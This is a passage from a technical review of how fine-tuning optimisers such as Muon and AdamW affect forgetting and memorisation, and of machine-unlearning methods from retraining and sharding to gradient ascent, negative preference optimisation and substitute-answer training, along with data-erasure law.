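Liu and colleagues pretrained one GPT-2 model with AdamW and another with Muon, then fine-tuned each with both optimisers on mathematics, instructions and code. They tried a range of learning rates for each optimiser and compared the trade-offs between learning and forgetting. The optimiser used in pretraining gave the better trade-off in every case. AdamW also worked best on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, which its developers had pretrained with AdamW. The researchers had no Muon-pretrained model of that size, so they could not run the opposite test.

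Their explanation starts from an approximation for the forgetting caused by a change ΔW to one layer:

forgetting ≈ ½ · average of ‖ΔW x‖²

where x is the layer's input when the model processes pretraining text. In AdamW-trained models, these inputs are sparser, with a few large values and many small ones, than in Muon-trained models. Under strong simplifying assumptions, the researchers proved that the pretraining optimiser comes close to the least forgetting for a given amount of learning, because its updates suit the inputs it helped to create.

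In *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?*, Qu, Huang and Horvath (2026) tuned two 561-million-parameter models to similar benchmark scores before fine-tuning them on Wikipedia text, so that a difference in starting scores would not confound the comparison. The table gives perplexity on that text as a share of its value before fine-tuning, averaged over three runs.

| Pretraining optimiser | Fine-tuned with Adam | Fine-tuned with Muon |
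|---|---|---|
| Adam | 0.710 | 0.719 |
| Muon | 0.739 | 0.716 |

When Llama 2 was fully fine-tuned, it scored 57.4% on a mathematics test with Muon and 61.7% with Adam, but the choice of optimiser made almost no difference to commonsense reasoning. These scores measure learning rather than forgetting. A mismatch between the pretraining and fine-tuning optimisers also lowered the best learning rate for fine-tuning, which suggests that the model had become easier to damage.

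The gap between Muon and Adam nearly disappeared when Qu and colleagues used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and adds the product of two small trained matrices to each large weight matrix. Muon's mathematics score rose to 59.6%, but Adam's fell to the same level. LoRA therefore made Muon usable on an Adam-trained model, but the result was still worse than the best full fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues found that for every LoRA model they trained, full fine-tuning at some setting learned as much and forgot less.

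The rule that fine-tuning should use the same optimiser as pretraining is better established for AdamW-trained models than for Muon-trained ones. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (Li, Gai and colleagues, 2026) also found AdamW consistently better for fine-tuning AdamW-trained models. Neither optimiser was consistently better for fine-tuning the paper's Muon-trained models.

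### AdamW overtakes Muon as the data grows

Developers who use the same optimiser for pretraining and fine-tuning still have to choose which one. Li and colleagues compared the two optimisers in nearly 600 pretraining runs and 29,000 fine-tuning runs. Their models had 30 to 600 million parameters and were pretrained on 5 to 2,560 tokens per parameter, with a maximum of 40 for the largest models. Each fine-tuning run used 20 million tokens from one of four datasets. For models pretrained with Muon, the researchers pooled the results from both fine-tuning optimisers.

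Muon had the better frontier on most tasks when there was little pretraining data, but AdamW did when there was more. The table shows the smallest number of tokens per parameter at which AdamW was ahead.

| Parameters | Instructions (Alpaca) | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Music (MusicPile) | Mathematics questions (StackMathQA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 million | 160 | 80 | 640 | 320 |
| 60 million | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
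| 100 million | 80 | 40 | 80 | 40 |
| 300 million | 40 | 10 | 40 | 20 |
| 600 million | 20 | 5 | 10 | 10 |

Each amount tested was double the previous one, so these values are approximate. In the 600-million-parameter models, AdamW was already ahead on school mathematics at the smallest amount tested. The reversal happened even though Muon had a lower pretraining loss at every model size and amount of data.

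Poor tuning of the learning rate is unlikely to explain the reversal. The researchers chose the best rate for each optimiser at every model size and amount of data, then repeated the comparison with base models trained at higher rates, and the reversal remained. It also mostly persisted when they mixed old data into fine-tuning or penalised changes to important weights, although these measures moved some crossovers from 80 to 320 tokens per parameter. But they kept weight decay at 0.1 throughout. Wang and Aitchison found that the best weight decay for AdamW falls as the dataset grows, so the fixed value may have put one or both optimisers at a disadvantage in the longest runs.

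A test with random noise helps explain the reversal. The researchers added noise to the weights of models in 36 combinations of model size and amount of data. AdamW's models withstood more noise than Muon's in all 36, typically 1.4 times as much. Muon's models were therefore more fragile even with little data, but their lower starting loss more than made up for it. As the data grew, the extra damage to Muon's models increased until AdamW's models did better.

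Since the crossover comes earlier in larger models, it could affect production models such as Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, whose developers used Muon or a variant. But those models are hundreds of times larger than the largest model in this experiment, and nobody has run the same comparison at their scale.

### The margin-to-spread ratio

Li and colleagues propose a measure of how easily fine-tuning could upset a prediction. Before computing probabilities, a language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. The margin-to-spread ratio is

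(correct logit − average wrong logit) / (standard deviation of the wrong logits)

A higher ratio means that the correct token is further ahead of the wrong tokens, relative to how much the wrong tokens differ from one another. Two models can give the correct token the same probability and still have different ratios, as in this invented example with three wrong tokens.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
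| Correct logit | 10 | 11.88 |
| Wrong logits | 4, 2, 0 | 6, 2, −2 |
| Probability of the correct token | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| Average margin | 8 | 9.88 |
| Spread | 1.63 | 3.27 |
| Margin-to-spread ratio | 4.9 | 3.0 |

Suppose random noise changes every logit, with a standard deviation equal to the model's own spread. The researchers' formula guarantees that, on average, at least 89% of wrong tokens stay below the correct one in model A, and at least 75% in model B. Both models have the same loss on this token, so the loss doesn't reveal this difference.

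However, if the noise has a standard deviation of 3 in both models, the guarantees are nearly equal, at 76% for A and 77% for B. The ratio is therefore informative only if fine-tuning disturbs widely spread logits more than closely spaced ones.

Among the pretrained language models, those trained with Muon had the higher ratio when there was little training data, and those trained with AdamW had the higher ratio when there was a lot, which matches the direction of the fine-tuning results. Across 72 models, those with higher ratios also tended to tolerate more noise in their weights (rank correlation 0.83). But when there was little training data, the AdamW models tolerated more noise even though the Muon models had the higher ratio. The ratio seems better at ranking models trained with one optimiser than at comparing optimisers.

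The supporting theorem does not explain AdamW's advantage. It compares Muon with plain gradient descent over a single step in a simple network that stores random pairs. As the number of pairs grows, gradient descent's ratio rises to about 1.18 times Muon's. But when the researchers simulated a first AdamW step, its ratio reached only 0.93 times Muon's at the largest amount of data they tried.

### Memorising shuffled text

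The reversal concerns average loss on old and new data, so it doesn't show whether models trained with Muon forget particular passages sooner. Only one of these Muon studies, by Liu and colleagues, tested exact recall of training texts. They trained models on a mixture of ordinary sequences and sequences of shuffled tokens, which a model can learn only by rote. They then gave each model 128 tokens and checked whether it produced the next eight exactly.

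| Optimiser | Ordinary text | Shuffled text | Final training loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | 44.8% | 12.2% | 1.143 |
| AdamW | 49.8% | 7.0% | 1.440 |
| Plain gradient descent | 60.3% | 1.3% | 2.310 |

Muon memorised more of the shuffled text and less of the ordinary text than AdamW, so its lower training loss does not mean that it learned everything better. Shuffled text resembles the random canaries used in the insertion experiments, which suggests that Muon could make a model more likely to memorise a telephone number or an access code. The researchers did not then train the models on other data, so it is unknown whether these memories would also last longer. An insertion experiment like the one on AdEMAMix could test this, using texts matched for how well each model had initially learned them.

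## Removal with a guarantee: retraining, sharding and isolated parameters

Ordinary forgetting gives developers little control over which texts a model loses, and it can leave traces that a stronger test would find. A person who asks a company to delete their data wants assurance about that specific data. The simplest way to provide that assurance is to delete the data and retrain the model from scratch. For a large language model, this costs about as much as the original training run, so researchers have looked for cheaper procedures with the same guarantee, or nearly the same.

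### Exact unlearning

Training involves chance, because developers start from random weights and shuffle the data. The same dataset can therefore produce many different models, some more likely than others. Let D be the training data and F the forget set, which is the part to remove. A procedure achieves exact unlearning if, for every D and F,

distribution of Unlearn(model trained on D, F) = distribution of Train(D without F)

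The definition compares distributions because there is no single correct retrained model. As Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) explain in *Machine Unlearning*, models trained on the same data can have different weights. They also explain that different datasets can produce the same weights, so inspecting a finished model can't prove that it was trained without F, and the proof has to come from the procedure that produced it.

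Cao and Yang introduced the term "machine unlearning" in their 2015 paper *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning*. They measured the completeness of removal as the share of test inputs on which the unlearned system and a retrained one gave the same answer. Their method rewrites a learning algorithm so that it uses the data only through a small number of sums. Suppose a spam filter has counted 1,000 spam messages, of which 40 contain the word "prize". To unlearn one of those 40, the filter changes its estimate from 40/1,000 to 39/999, exactly as retraining would. For Zozzle, a detector of malicious JavaScript, such an update took about a second, compared with 26 hours for retraining.

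The final weights of a model trained with AdamW are a sum that includes a decayed update from each training step. But subtracting one text's update would not unlearn the text, because the text also affected every later gradient.

### Approximate unlearning

Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, relaxed the requirement from equal probabilities to similar ones. Their ε-certified removal requires that

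e^(−ε) ≤ P(unlearned model is in T) / P(retrained model is in T) ≤ e^ε

for every dataset, every removed example and every set of possible models T. Exact unlearning is the case ε = 0. If ε is 0.1, no outcome is more than 1.11 times as likely under one procedure as under the other, and if ε is 1, the limit is 2.72 times. Suppose that someone receives a model and has to guess which of the two procedures produced it, starting from even odds. They will be right at most 52% of the time with an ε of 0.1, and at most 73% with an ε of 1.

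A looser version adds a second tolerance, δ:

P(unlearned model is in T) ≤ e^ε · P(retrained model is in T) + δ

The same must hold with the two models swapped. Roughly, δ limits the probability that the ratio bound fails. Guo and colleagues set δ to 0.0001 in their experiments.

Unlearned weights can be close to the retrained ones and still reveal that the removed data was used in training. Guo and colleagues describe a linear model in which one weight is zero unless a particular example was in the training data. If an unlearning procedure shrinks this weight to a tiny non-zero value, anyone who reads the weight can still tell that the example was there.

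Differential privacy gives the same kind of bound for every example in advance, so a model trained that way meets the approximate definition without further change. The noise it needs usually reduces accuracy a lot, though, and ε cannot be zero, because then no example could influence the model and it would learn nothing from the data.

### The dispute over the word

Most methods that researchers call unlearning meet neither definition. Yoon, Jun and No (2026) argue in *Position* that the term should apply only to removing a precisely specified forget set, with a retrained model as the reference. Many methods for language models instead train the model to refuse a question, give a different answer or become confused about a subject. If a benchmark counts wrong answers as success, a model that refuses everything gets the best score, even though a retrained model would often get the answer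 partly right.

One example is a developer who trains a model on another company's mathematical solutions without permission and later has to unlearn them. If the model stops answering the questions those solutions were for but keeps the improvement in mathematics, the data still influences it.

Yoon and colleagues also set out a reasonable case for using the term more loosely. Retraining a frontier model as a reference may cost too much. A developer who wants to remove a dangerous skill may be unable to list the documents that taught it, and may care only that users can't access it. Strict unlearning can also do less than people expect. If a telephone number appears on ten web pages and the forget set contains only one of them, a model that has perfectly unlearned that page may still recite the number.

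Yoon and colleagues would accept "unlearning" as an umbrella term if researchers qualified it and tied each qualifier to a stated guarantee. That seems more practical, since the broad usage is already common and the confusion comes mainly from claims that don't match the tests behind them.

### Sharded training

Bourtoule and colleagues made exact unlearning cheaper by limiting how much of a system any one example can affect. Their method is called SISA, for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated:

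1. Divide the data at random into S shards, putting each example in only one.
2. Train a separate model on each shard, with no exchange of gradients between models.
3. Within each shard, add the data in R slices. Train on the first slice and save a checkpoint, then train on the first two and save another, and so on.
4. To use the system, run all the models and combine their predictions, either by a vote or by averaging their probabilities.

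To delete an example, the developer finds the shard that contains it, returns to the checkpoint saved before the example's slice was added, and retrains that shard's model without the example. The other models don't need retraining because they were not trained on it.

With 10 shards, one deletion requires retraining at most a tenth of the system. Slicing reduces that retraining by up to a third on average if total training time stays the same. With 10 slices per shard, the expected computation for one deletion falls from 10% of a full retraining to 7%.

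The saving shrinks quickly as requests accumulate. If a developer handles K randomly located deletions together, a given shard escapes all of them with probability (1 − 1/S)^K, so the expected number of shards to retrain is

S · (1 − (1 − 1/S)^K)

The table gives this as a share of the whole system, ignoring slices.

| Deletions | 10 shards | 100 shards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% |
| 10 | 65% | 10% |
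| 30 | 96% | 26% |
| 50 | 99.5% | 39% |
| 300 | 100% | 95% |

Fifty deletions affect 9.95 of 10 shards on average. Bourtoule and colleagues likewise found that the speed-up disappears at about three deletions per shard. Handling the 50 requests one by one would take even more compute, nearly as much as five full retrainings.

The same arithmetic applies to a single text with many copies. If 50 copies of a passage are scattered at random over 10 shards, deleting the passage means retraining almost everything. Putting all the copies in one shard would avoid this, but the developer would have to find them before training, including those with slightly different wording. This case matters most for language models because most of the text they memorise is repeated.

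Using more shards reduces the retraining needed for each deletion but leaves each model with less data. With 20 shards of 50 slices each, retraining with SISA was 4.63 times as fast as retraining the full system after 8 deletions from a dataset of shopping records, and 2.45 times as fast after 18 deletions from a collection of house-number photographs. Accuracy fell by less than 2 percentage points. On ImageNet, a much harder image collection with 1,000 categories, retraining was only 1.36 times as fast after 39 deletions, and the share of images with the correct label among the system's top five guesses fell by 19 percentage points.

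Starting each shard's model from one already trained on other data reduced the loss of accuracy. With 10 shards, accuracy on a 100-category image task was then about 4 percentage points below that of a single model. But the guarantee doesn't cover the data used to train the starting model, which for a language model would be nearly all the training data. Bourtoule and colleagues didn't test language models, and a system of ten language models would have to run all ten to produce each token.

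The saved checkpoints of a language model trained in a single pass are something like slices. The developer can return to the last checkpoint before the model used a text and repeat the rest of the run without it. For one text at a random position, this means repeating half the run on average. For K texts, the developer has to go back to before the earliest one, so the expected share of the run to repeat is K/(K + 1), or 98% for 50 texts. Removing the earliest texts requires the most retraining, although the finished model has usually forgotten those texts most.

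### Certified removal and its limits

For simple models, Guo and colleagues avoid retraining altogether. They consider linear classifiers whose loss is convex, with a penalty on large weights that gives the loss a single lowest point w*. Removing an example moves that point slightly, and one step of Newton's method estimates where it goes:

w⁻ = w* + H⁻¹Δ

Here Δ is the gradient, at w*, of the removed example's share of the loss, and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss on the remaining data. The step cancels the removed example's influence on the weights, moving them further in directions where the loss on the remaining data is flatter.

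The estimate is slightly off, and the error could reveal the deleted example. Guo and colleagues therefore add a random linear term to the loss during the original training, large enough to hide errors up to a chosen size. Each deletion adds to the error, and the developer has to retrain once the total reaches that limit.

One test used a linear classifier trained on features that a large image network had extracted from photographs of scenes. Supporting more than 10,000 deletions at an ε of 1 reduced the classifier's accuracy from 88.6% to 83.3%. Each deletion took about half a second, compared with two minutes for retraining. A second test applied the same method to film reviews, using features from the language model RoBERTa. In both tests the guarantee covered only the final linear layer. The network that extracted the features had been trained on public data that nobody was asking to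 remove.

Several things prevent the method from working on a whole language model:

- The loss is not convex, so an early example may have determined which low point the training run approached. A small correction at the end can't reproduce the route that training would have taken without it.
- The formula assumes that training has reached the lowest point, whereas developers stop pretraining when their budget for data or computing runs out.
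- The Hessian has a row and a column for every weight. For a model with a billion weights that is 10¹⁸ entries, and the cost of inverting the matrix grows with the cube of the number of weights.

Approximating the Hessian could ease the last problem but would not restore the guarantee. Guo and colleagues state that their method does not support non-convex losses.

### Leaving the data out

A developer who knows in advance which data is unwanted can filter it out before training. The resulting model satisfies the exact definition for everything the filter removed, so researchers measure other methods against filtering.

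*Deep Ignorance* (2025), by O'Brien and colleagues, tested filtering hazardous biology out of the training data. Fine-tuning the knowledge back in was harder with the filtered models than with models treated after training. The weakness is that the filter is imprecise. According to *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), by Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, the classifier that found 98% of the hazardous documents was right about only 44% of the documents it flagged, and the developers lost more than 8% of their training data. The models could also still use hazardous information that an attacker put in the prompt.

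Removing documents from a model's training data doesn't always remove the ability they teach. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, October 2026) reported that the Chinese company Moonshot had removed cyberattack material from the training of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model. This cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, still far above its predecessor's 33%. The score alone doesn't show whether the filter missed relevant documents or the model could work out the techniques from ordinary programming knowledge.

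Filtering may work better in larger models. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) trained models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters with and without certain specialist subjects, using about the Chinchilla-optimal amount of data. They measured knowledge of a subject by the compute ratio, the share of its training that an ordinary model needs to reach the same loss. On the missing subjects, this ratio fell as the models grew. They suggest that small models mostly learn general features of language, which they can learn from any text, while larger ones also learn specialist content found only in the missing documents.

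### Confining data to removable weights

Filtering requires a separate training run for every combination of subjects a developer might want to leave out. A developer can instead train once on everything but store chosen subjects in weights that can be deleted later. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) does this by blocking parts of the gradient. The model processes all text normally, but when a batch contains marked data, the update changes mainly a reserved set of weights. Deleting those weights after training should remove what the model learned from the marked data.

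The first test of gradient routing aimed to remove stories about forests and trees from a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. When every such story was labelled, filtering was more robust. When some labels were missing, gradient routing removed more than filtering did, but it also made the model worse at predicting the other stories.

Cloud and colleagues call this advantage "absorption". Once the reserved weights have specialised in a subject, they also help predict unlabelled text about it, so training puts less pressure on the rest of the model to learn it.

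Removal was less selective in a test on a model with 700 million parameters. The researchers routed only 20 words and word fragments related to virology, such as "virus" and "genome", to the reserved weights. Deleting those weights raised the loss by 1.94 on general web text and by 1.69 on biology papers. The researchers then repaired the model with 32 steps of training on general text and tried to restore its knowledge of virology with two example documents. Afterward, the loss was still 0.18 above its original level on the biology papers and 0.03 above it on general text.

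Shilov and colleagues reduced the damage to the rest of the model. In each layer of a 254-million-parameter model, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads (which carry information between token positions) and 64 of the 4,096 feed-forward units. Training on Wikipedia articles labelled as biology updated only these weights. For a tenth of the other articles, they switched the reserved weights off so that the model learned to work without them. The remaining articles trained the whole model as usual.

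After deletion, the model was worse at biology than a model trained without the labelled articles. This is an error by the exact definition, which takes the filtered model as the target, but an advantage for a developer who wants to remove a subject, since it suggests that the deleted parameters had also absorbed biology from articles with other labels. Relearning biology to the level of an ordinary model took 92 million tokens of biology text, compared with 85 million for the filtered model and 13 million for a model altered after training. On general text, the method reduced performance by as much as training with about 5% less compute would.

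Smaller experiments measured how much knowledge of the forget set leaks into the other weights. A 64-million-parameter model was trained on English and Spanish stories, with Spanish as the forget set, and processed 144 million unlabeled Spanish tokens. After the isolated parameters were deleted, the model retained as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from about 1 million tokens, a leak of 0.7%. Larger models leaked less, though the experiments only covered models with 8 to 64 million parameters.

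Roland and colleagues extended the idea to several subjects at once with GRAM, which adds a small feed-forward module for each subject to every layer. The main comparison used models of 800 million parameters, trained on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million on each of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. One GRAM run gave results close to those of five separately filtered models, with a fifth of the total training compute. Active modules enlarged the feed-forward layers by at most 10%. When only half the data was labelled, the compute ratio on removed subjects was 0.60 for GRAM and 0.85 for filtering.

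GRAM's results continued to track those of filtering in models of up to 5 billion parameters. However, the researchers ran the two largest sizes only once each, and one GRAM result at 5 billion did not fit the trend. They also did not test whether the separation survives the later training that turns a base model into an assistant.

### Which of these designs carry a guarantee

Neither GRAM nor Shilov and colleagues' method meets the definition of exact unlearning. In the main GRAM experiment, each batch from a specialist subject had a 50% chance of updating the shared weights as well. Shilov and colleagues blocked such updates for labelled text, but most other articles passed through the model with the reserved weights switched on, so what those weights had learned from biology affected the gradients from those articles. The evidence that removal worked comes from tests of loss and relearning,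 and a better test could find knowledge that these missed.

Roland and colleagues also tested a stricter separation, in which they trained a model on general text alone, froze it, and trained a LoRA adapter for each subject. Removing an adapter leaves a model that never trained on that subject's labelled data, so the unlearning of that data is exact. In their experiments, the adapters did about as well as GRAM with one subject switched on, but worse when several adapters were combined. The researchers warn that adapters may lack the capacity for larger amounts of specialist data.

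FlexOlmo, an experimental model from the Allen Institute for AI, similarly separates data by owner. Each owner trains an "expert" network alongside a frozen public model, and developers can include or leave out that expert when they run the combined model.

All these designs require the developer to decide before training what might need to be removed. This suits a subject such as virology better than a deletion request from one person, whose data could be anywhere in the training set. Memorisation sinks, which Ghosal and colleagues proposed in 2025, apply the idea to individual training texts by directing their memorisation into particular feed-forward units. According to Roland and colleagues, a 2026 method from Ghosal and colleagues isolates many separate facts, but at a single model size and without restricting the updates that reach shared weights, so it has no exact guarantee either.

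### What erasure law requires

Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have their personal data erased in certain circumstances, for example when they withdraw their consent and the company has no other legal basis for using the data. The article has no specific rule for trained models, so whether it applies to them depends largely on whether their weights contain personal data.

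The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, said in its Opinion 28/2024 that regulators should decide case by case whether a model is anonymous. They should treat it as anonymous only if the chance of extracting personal data from it, or of obtaining such data through queries, is insignificant, considering all the means someone is reasonably likely to use. If a developer unlawfully trained a model on personal data, a regulator may order the developer to erase the data or, in some cases, the model itself.

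This standard is closer to an extraction test than to equality of distributions. A developer might meet it without exact unlearning, and exact unlearning of one web page about a person would not meet it if the model could still reveal that person's details from other pages.

Courts have reached different conclusions about whether models contain copies of the works they were trained on. In November 2025, a regional court in Munich ruled that song lyrics memorised in OpenAI's models were copies contained in the weights. The same month, the High Court in London ruled that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not itself an infringing copy, because it did not store the photographs used to train it.

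Enforcement of data-protection law is also unsettled. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) notes that Italy's regulator fined OpenAI €15 million in 2024 and that the company later had the decision set aside in court. The paper adds that a deployed assistant may hold the same information in search indexes, caches and stored conversations, where changing the model's weights will not remove it.

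## Methods that change the finished weights

A developer who can't afford to retrain a model, and who didn't isolate the unwanted data beforehand, has to work on the finished weights. This usually means a short round of fine-tuning with an objective that discourages the unwanted text. In their survey of unlearning, Xu and colleagues give most of these objectives one general form:

λ_f · (removal loss on the forget set) + λ_r · (ordinary loss on the retain set) + γ · (distance from the original model)

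The coefficients set how much each part counts, and many methods leave one part out. The methods differ mainly in the removal loss, and none provides the guarantees of exact or certified unlearning. Developers can also instruct a model in its prompt to avoid a subject, or filter its answers, but neither approach changes the weights.

### An invented author from Kuwait City

In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) created a test case that most later papers use. They had GPT-4 invent 200 authors, such as Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, born in Kuwait City in 1956, and write 20 questions and answers about each. They then fine-tuned a model on all 4,000 pairs. The task is to make the model forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. For comparison, they fine-tuned a reference model on the remaining authors only.

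The reference model has never trained on Basil's biography, but it can still write "was born in" after his name and might guess Kuwait from his surname. In *TULIP*, Kim, Shen and colleagues (2026) took a Llama 3.1 model that had not trained on ten of the authors and gave it each question about them, with the answer up to a given token. It predicted the next token correctly 61% of the time. Good unlearning should therefore leave most words in these answers unchanged and change only the parts that depend on the biography.

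### Gradient ascent

The oldest removal method for language models reverses the training step. In *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*, Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022) adjusted the weights to raise the usual next-token loss on the text to be removed. They removed 200-token passages from GPT-Neo models with 125 million to 2.7 billion parameters. They counted a passage as forgotten once the model reproduced it no better than an average unseen text.

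Removing a few passages at a time this way did little harm to general ability. In the most extreme cases it even helped, with the 1.3-billion-parameter model's score on one language test rising from 57.4% to 67.5%. Removing many passages at once badly damaged the models, but removing them in successive small groups reduced the damage. How hard a passage was to remove also depended on the type of text, such as computer code or Wikipedia articles.

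Part of the damage from gradient ascent comes from the shape of the loss. If the model gives a token probability p, the gradient with respect to that token's score has size 1 − p. In ordinary training, the gradient therefore shrinks towards zero as the prediction improves. Under ascent, it grows as the prediction gets worse, from 0.01 when p is 0.99 to 0.99 when p is 0.01, so the updates are largest once the model has already forgotten the text. The loss has no upper limit at which they would stop. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) proved that in a simple classifier, ascent moves the weights away from their starting point at a steady rate for as long as it runs. The paper calls the resulting breakdown catastrophic collapse.

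Ascent also lowers the probability of every token in the text, including tokens unrelated to the unwanted knowledge. Eldan and Russinovich (2023), in *Who's Harry Potter?*, give the example of a passage in which Harry introduces himself with "My name is". Penalising the next word, "Harry", mostly teaches the model to misuse the phrase "my name is". For Basil, ascent lowers the probability of "was born in" as well as "Kuwait". A model might name a different city after a few steps and produce only repeated words after many more. In one of Maini and colleagues' examples, an answer about another invented author ended in "running running running".

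Even when a method successfully suppresses one answer, the model may reveal the same information through another. If a model asked to name a friend of Harry Potter gives "Ron" only a slightly higher probability than "Hermione", lowering the probability of "Ron" makes "Hermione" its first choice.

### Adding a retain term

The obvious remedy is to keep training on other data during the ascent. Maini and colleagues tested a version called gradient difference, which minimises

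−L(forget set) + L(retain set)

They drew one retained example for each forget example, so the amount of computation grew only with the size of the forget set. Another version replaced the second term with a penalty for changing the model's predictions on retained text, similar to the frozen-copy penalty that Marek and colleagues used in ordinary fine-tuning.

Both worked better than plain ascent, but the version with the prediction penalty gave the "running" answer after two passes over the forget set. The retain term pulls the model back without limiting the ascent. When Zhang and colleagues removed two authors, ascent brought the model closest to the reference after six steps, with or without a retain loss, and then rapidly made it worse. Developers would have to stop at the right moment, and the researchers found no pattern that predicted it.

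Zhao, Mohammadi Amiri and Magdon-Ismail (2026), in *Loss is Not Behavior*, trace the problem to the objective. Gradient difference minimises the retain loss minus ρ times the forget loss, where ρ sets the strength of the ascent. Retraining without the forget set corresponds to ρ = 0, so using any positive ρ means optimising for a different model, one that does worse on the forget set than a model that never trained on it.

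They derive the size of this overshoot exactly for linear regression. With a single forget example, their formula reduces to

error of the unlearned model = e / (1 − ρk)

where e is the retrained model's error on that example and k, the example's leverage, measures how distinctive it is compared with the retained data. Suppose k is 0.5. With ρ = 1, the unlearned model's error is twice that of the retrained model. With ρ = 1.8 it is ten times as large, and at ρ = 2 the objective no longer has a minimum. A small change in strength can thus separate moderate overshoot from collapse.

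For neural networks, the formula is only an approximation near the retrained model. But the researchers also compared methods on a small image classifier after bringing them all to the retrained model's loss on the forget set. The outputs still differed widely between methods and from the retrained model's, so stopping at the right forget loss is not enough to reproduce the retrained model's behavior.

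### Negative preference optimisation

Zhang and colleagues wanted ascent to slow down as the text became unlikely. They started from direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a model on pairs of answers to prefer one over the other, and removed the preferred answer from the formula. Let r be the current probability of the unwanted text divided by its probability under the original model. The loss, known as NPO, is

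(2/β) · log(1 + r^β)

and its gradient is the ascent gradient multiplied by

2r^β / (r^β + 1)

The constant β controls how soon the updates fade. At the start r is 1, so the weight is also 1 and the first step is the same as in gradient ascent.

| r | Weight, β = 1 | Weight, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.77 |
| 0.000001 | 0.000002 | 0.40 |

As β approaches zero, the weight stays close to 1 and NPO becomes ordinary ascent. Zhang and colleagues proved that ascent moves at a steady rate in a simple classifier. Under NPO, the distance in that classifier grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) likewise attributes NPO's stability to its loss having a fixed lower limit.

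The last row of the table matters because r covers the whole answer. Halving the probability of every token in a 20-token answer reduces r to about one millionth. With β = 1, the updates have almost stopped by then, although each token is still half as likely as before. With β = 0.1, they continue at 40% strength. A newer variant, SimNPO, drops the comparison with the original model and divides the log probability by the length of the answer.

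Combined with a retain loss, NPO mostly produced fluent answers with the wrong details. For example, a model might wrongly reply that Basil was born in Lisbon. The retain loss seems to help with this as well as protect other knowledge. When the researchers raised its weight from 0 to 2, the model's answers about the removed authors came closer to those of the reference model, but moved away again as the weight rose to 5. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the retain loss preserves sentence patterns while NPO removes the particular facts. That would explain why the two work better together, though the researchers did not test this explanation separately.

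*Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) compared the gradients of NPO and plain ascent and found that NPO's weaker updates had less effect on the targeted data. NPO also measures progress against the original model, which is the wrong baseline for a phrase like "was born in" because the reference model would assign it the same probability as the original did. Recent methods therefore often apply such losses only to selected tokens, or replace ascent altogether. *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* (2024) replaced ascent with a loss called IHL and kept most of the model's performance on other questions.

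### Training on replacement answers

A developer can instead train the model to give a different answer. Maini and colleagues paired each question in the forget set with one of 100 versions of "I don't know" and trained on those pairs together with the retain set. When asked where Basil was born, the model then replies that it isn't certain. This is ordinary training towards a target, so the loss does not grow out of control. Models trained this way typically fail by refusing too much, and Zhang and colleagues found that they also claimed ignorance of common knowledge. They also differ from the reference model, which would usually guess.

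Eldan and Russinovich tried to work out what that guess would be, in order to remove the Harry Potter books from a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. They first trained a copy of the model further on the books. Tokens whose scores rose in the copy were probably specific to the books, so they lowered those scores:

generic score = original score − α · max(0, copy's score − original score)

They set α to 5. Here is the same calculation with invented scores for the token after "Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in".

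| Next token | Original model | Copy with extra training | Generic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuwait | 10 | 12 | 0 |
| London | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Cairo | 7 | 6 | 7 |

"London" now has the highest score, so it becomes the training label. The formula ignores falls in score; otherwise, "Cairo" would have risen to 12 merely because the copy gave it a lower score.

This step fails when the original model already scores a name so highly that extra training hardly raises the score. Eldan and Russinovich therefore had GPT-4 list about 1,500 distinctive expressions from the books and suggest ordinary substitutes, such as "Mystic Academy" for "Hogwarts". They ran the original model on the altered text and used its predictions as labels for the unaltered text. For Basil, a developer might substitute "Peter Hale" and train the model to continue Basil's name as it would continue Peter's. This goes slightly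 too far because it also removes the clue in Basil's surname.

Substitution can create contradictions, such as a character called Harry introducing himself as Jon, and the model learned to make the same kind of mistake. The researchers reduced the problem by leaving names out of the loss after their first appearance in a passage.

The final training took about 150 steps and one hour of GPU time. After 120 steps, the probability that the model would follow "Harry Potter studies" with "magic" had fallen from 22% to almost zero. Neither half of the method worked as well alone. When asked who Harry Potter is, the new model described him as a British actor, writer and director. This error is harmless because Potter is fictional, but a confident false statement about a real person could be worse than a refusal. The model also still included Hogwarts in a list of fictional schools. Eldan and Russinovich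 expect the method to work less well on non-fiction, which has fewer distinctive names to replace and more abstract ideas.

### Misdirecting internal activations

The methods so far define their loss on the model's output. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced for hazardous knowledge, works on activations, the lists of numbers that one layer passes to the next. Its loss is

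average over forget tokens of ‖h − c·u‖² + α · average over retained tokens of ‖h − h₀‖²

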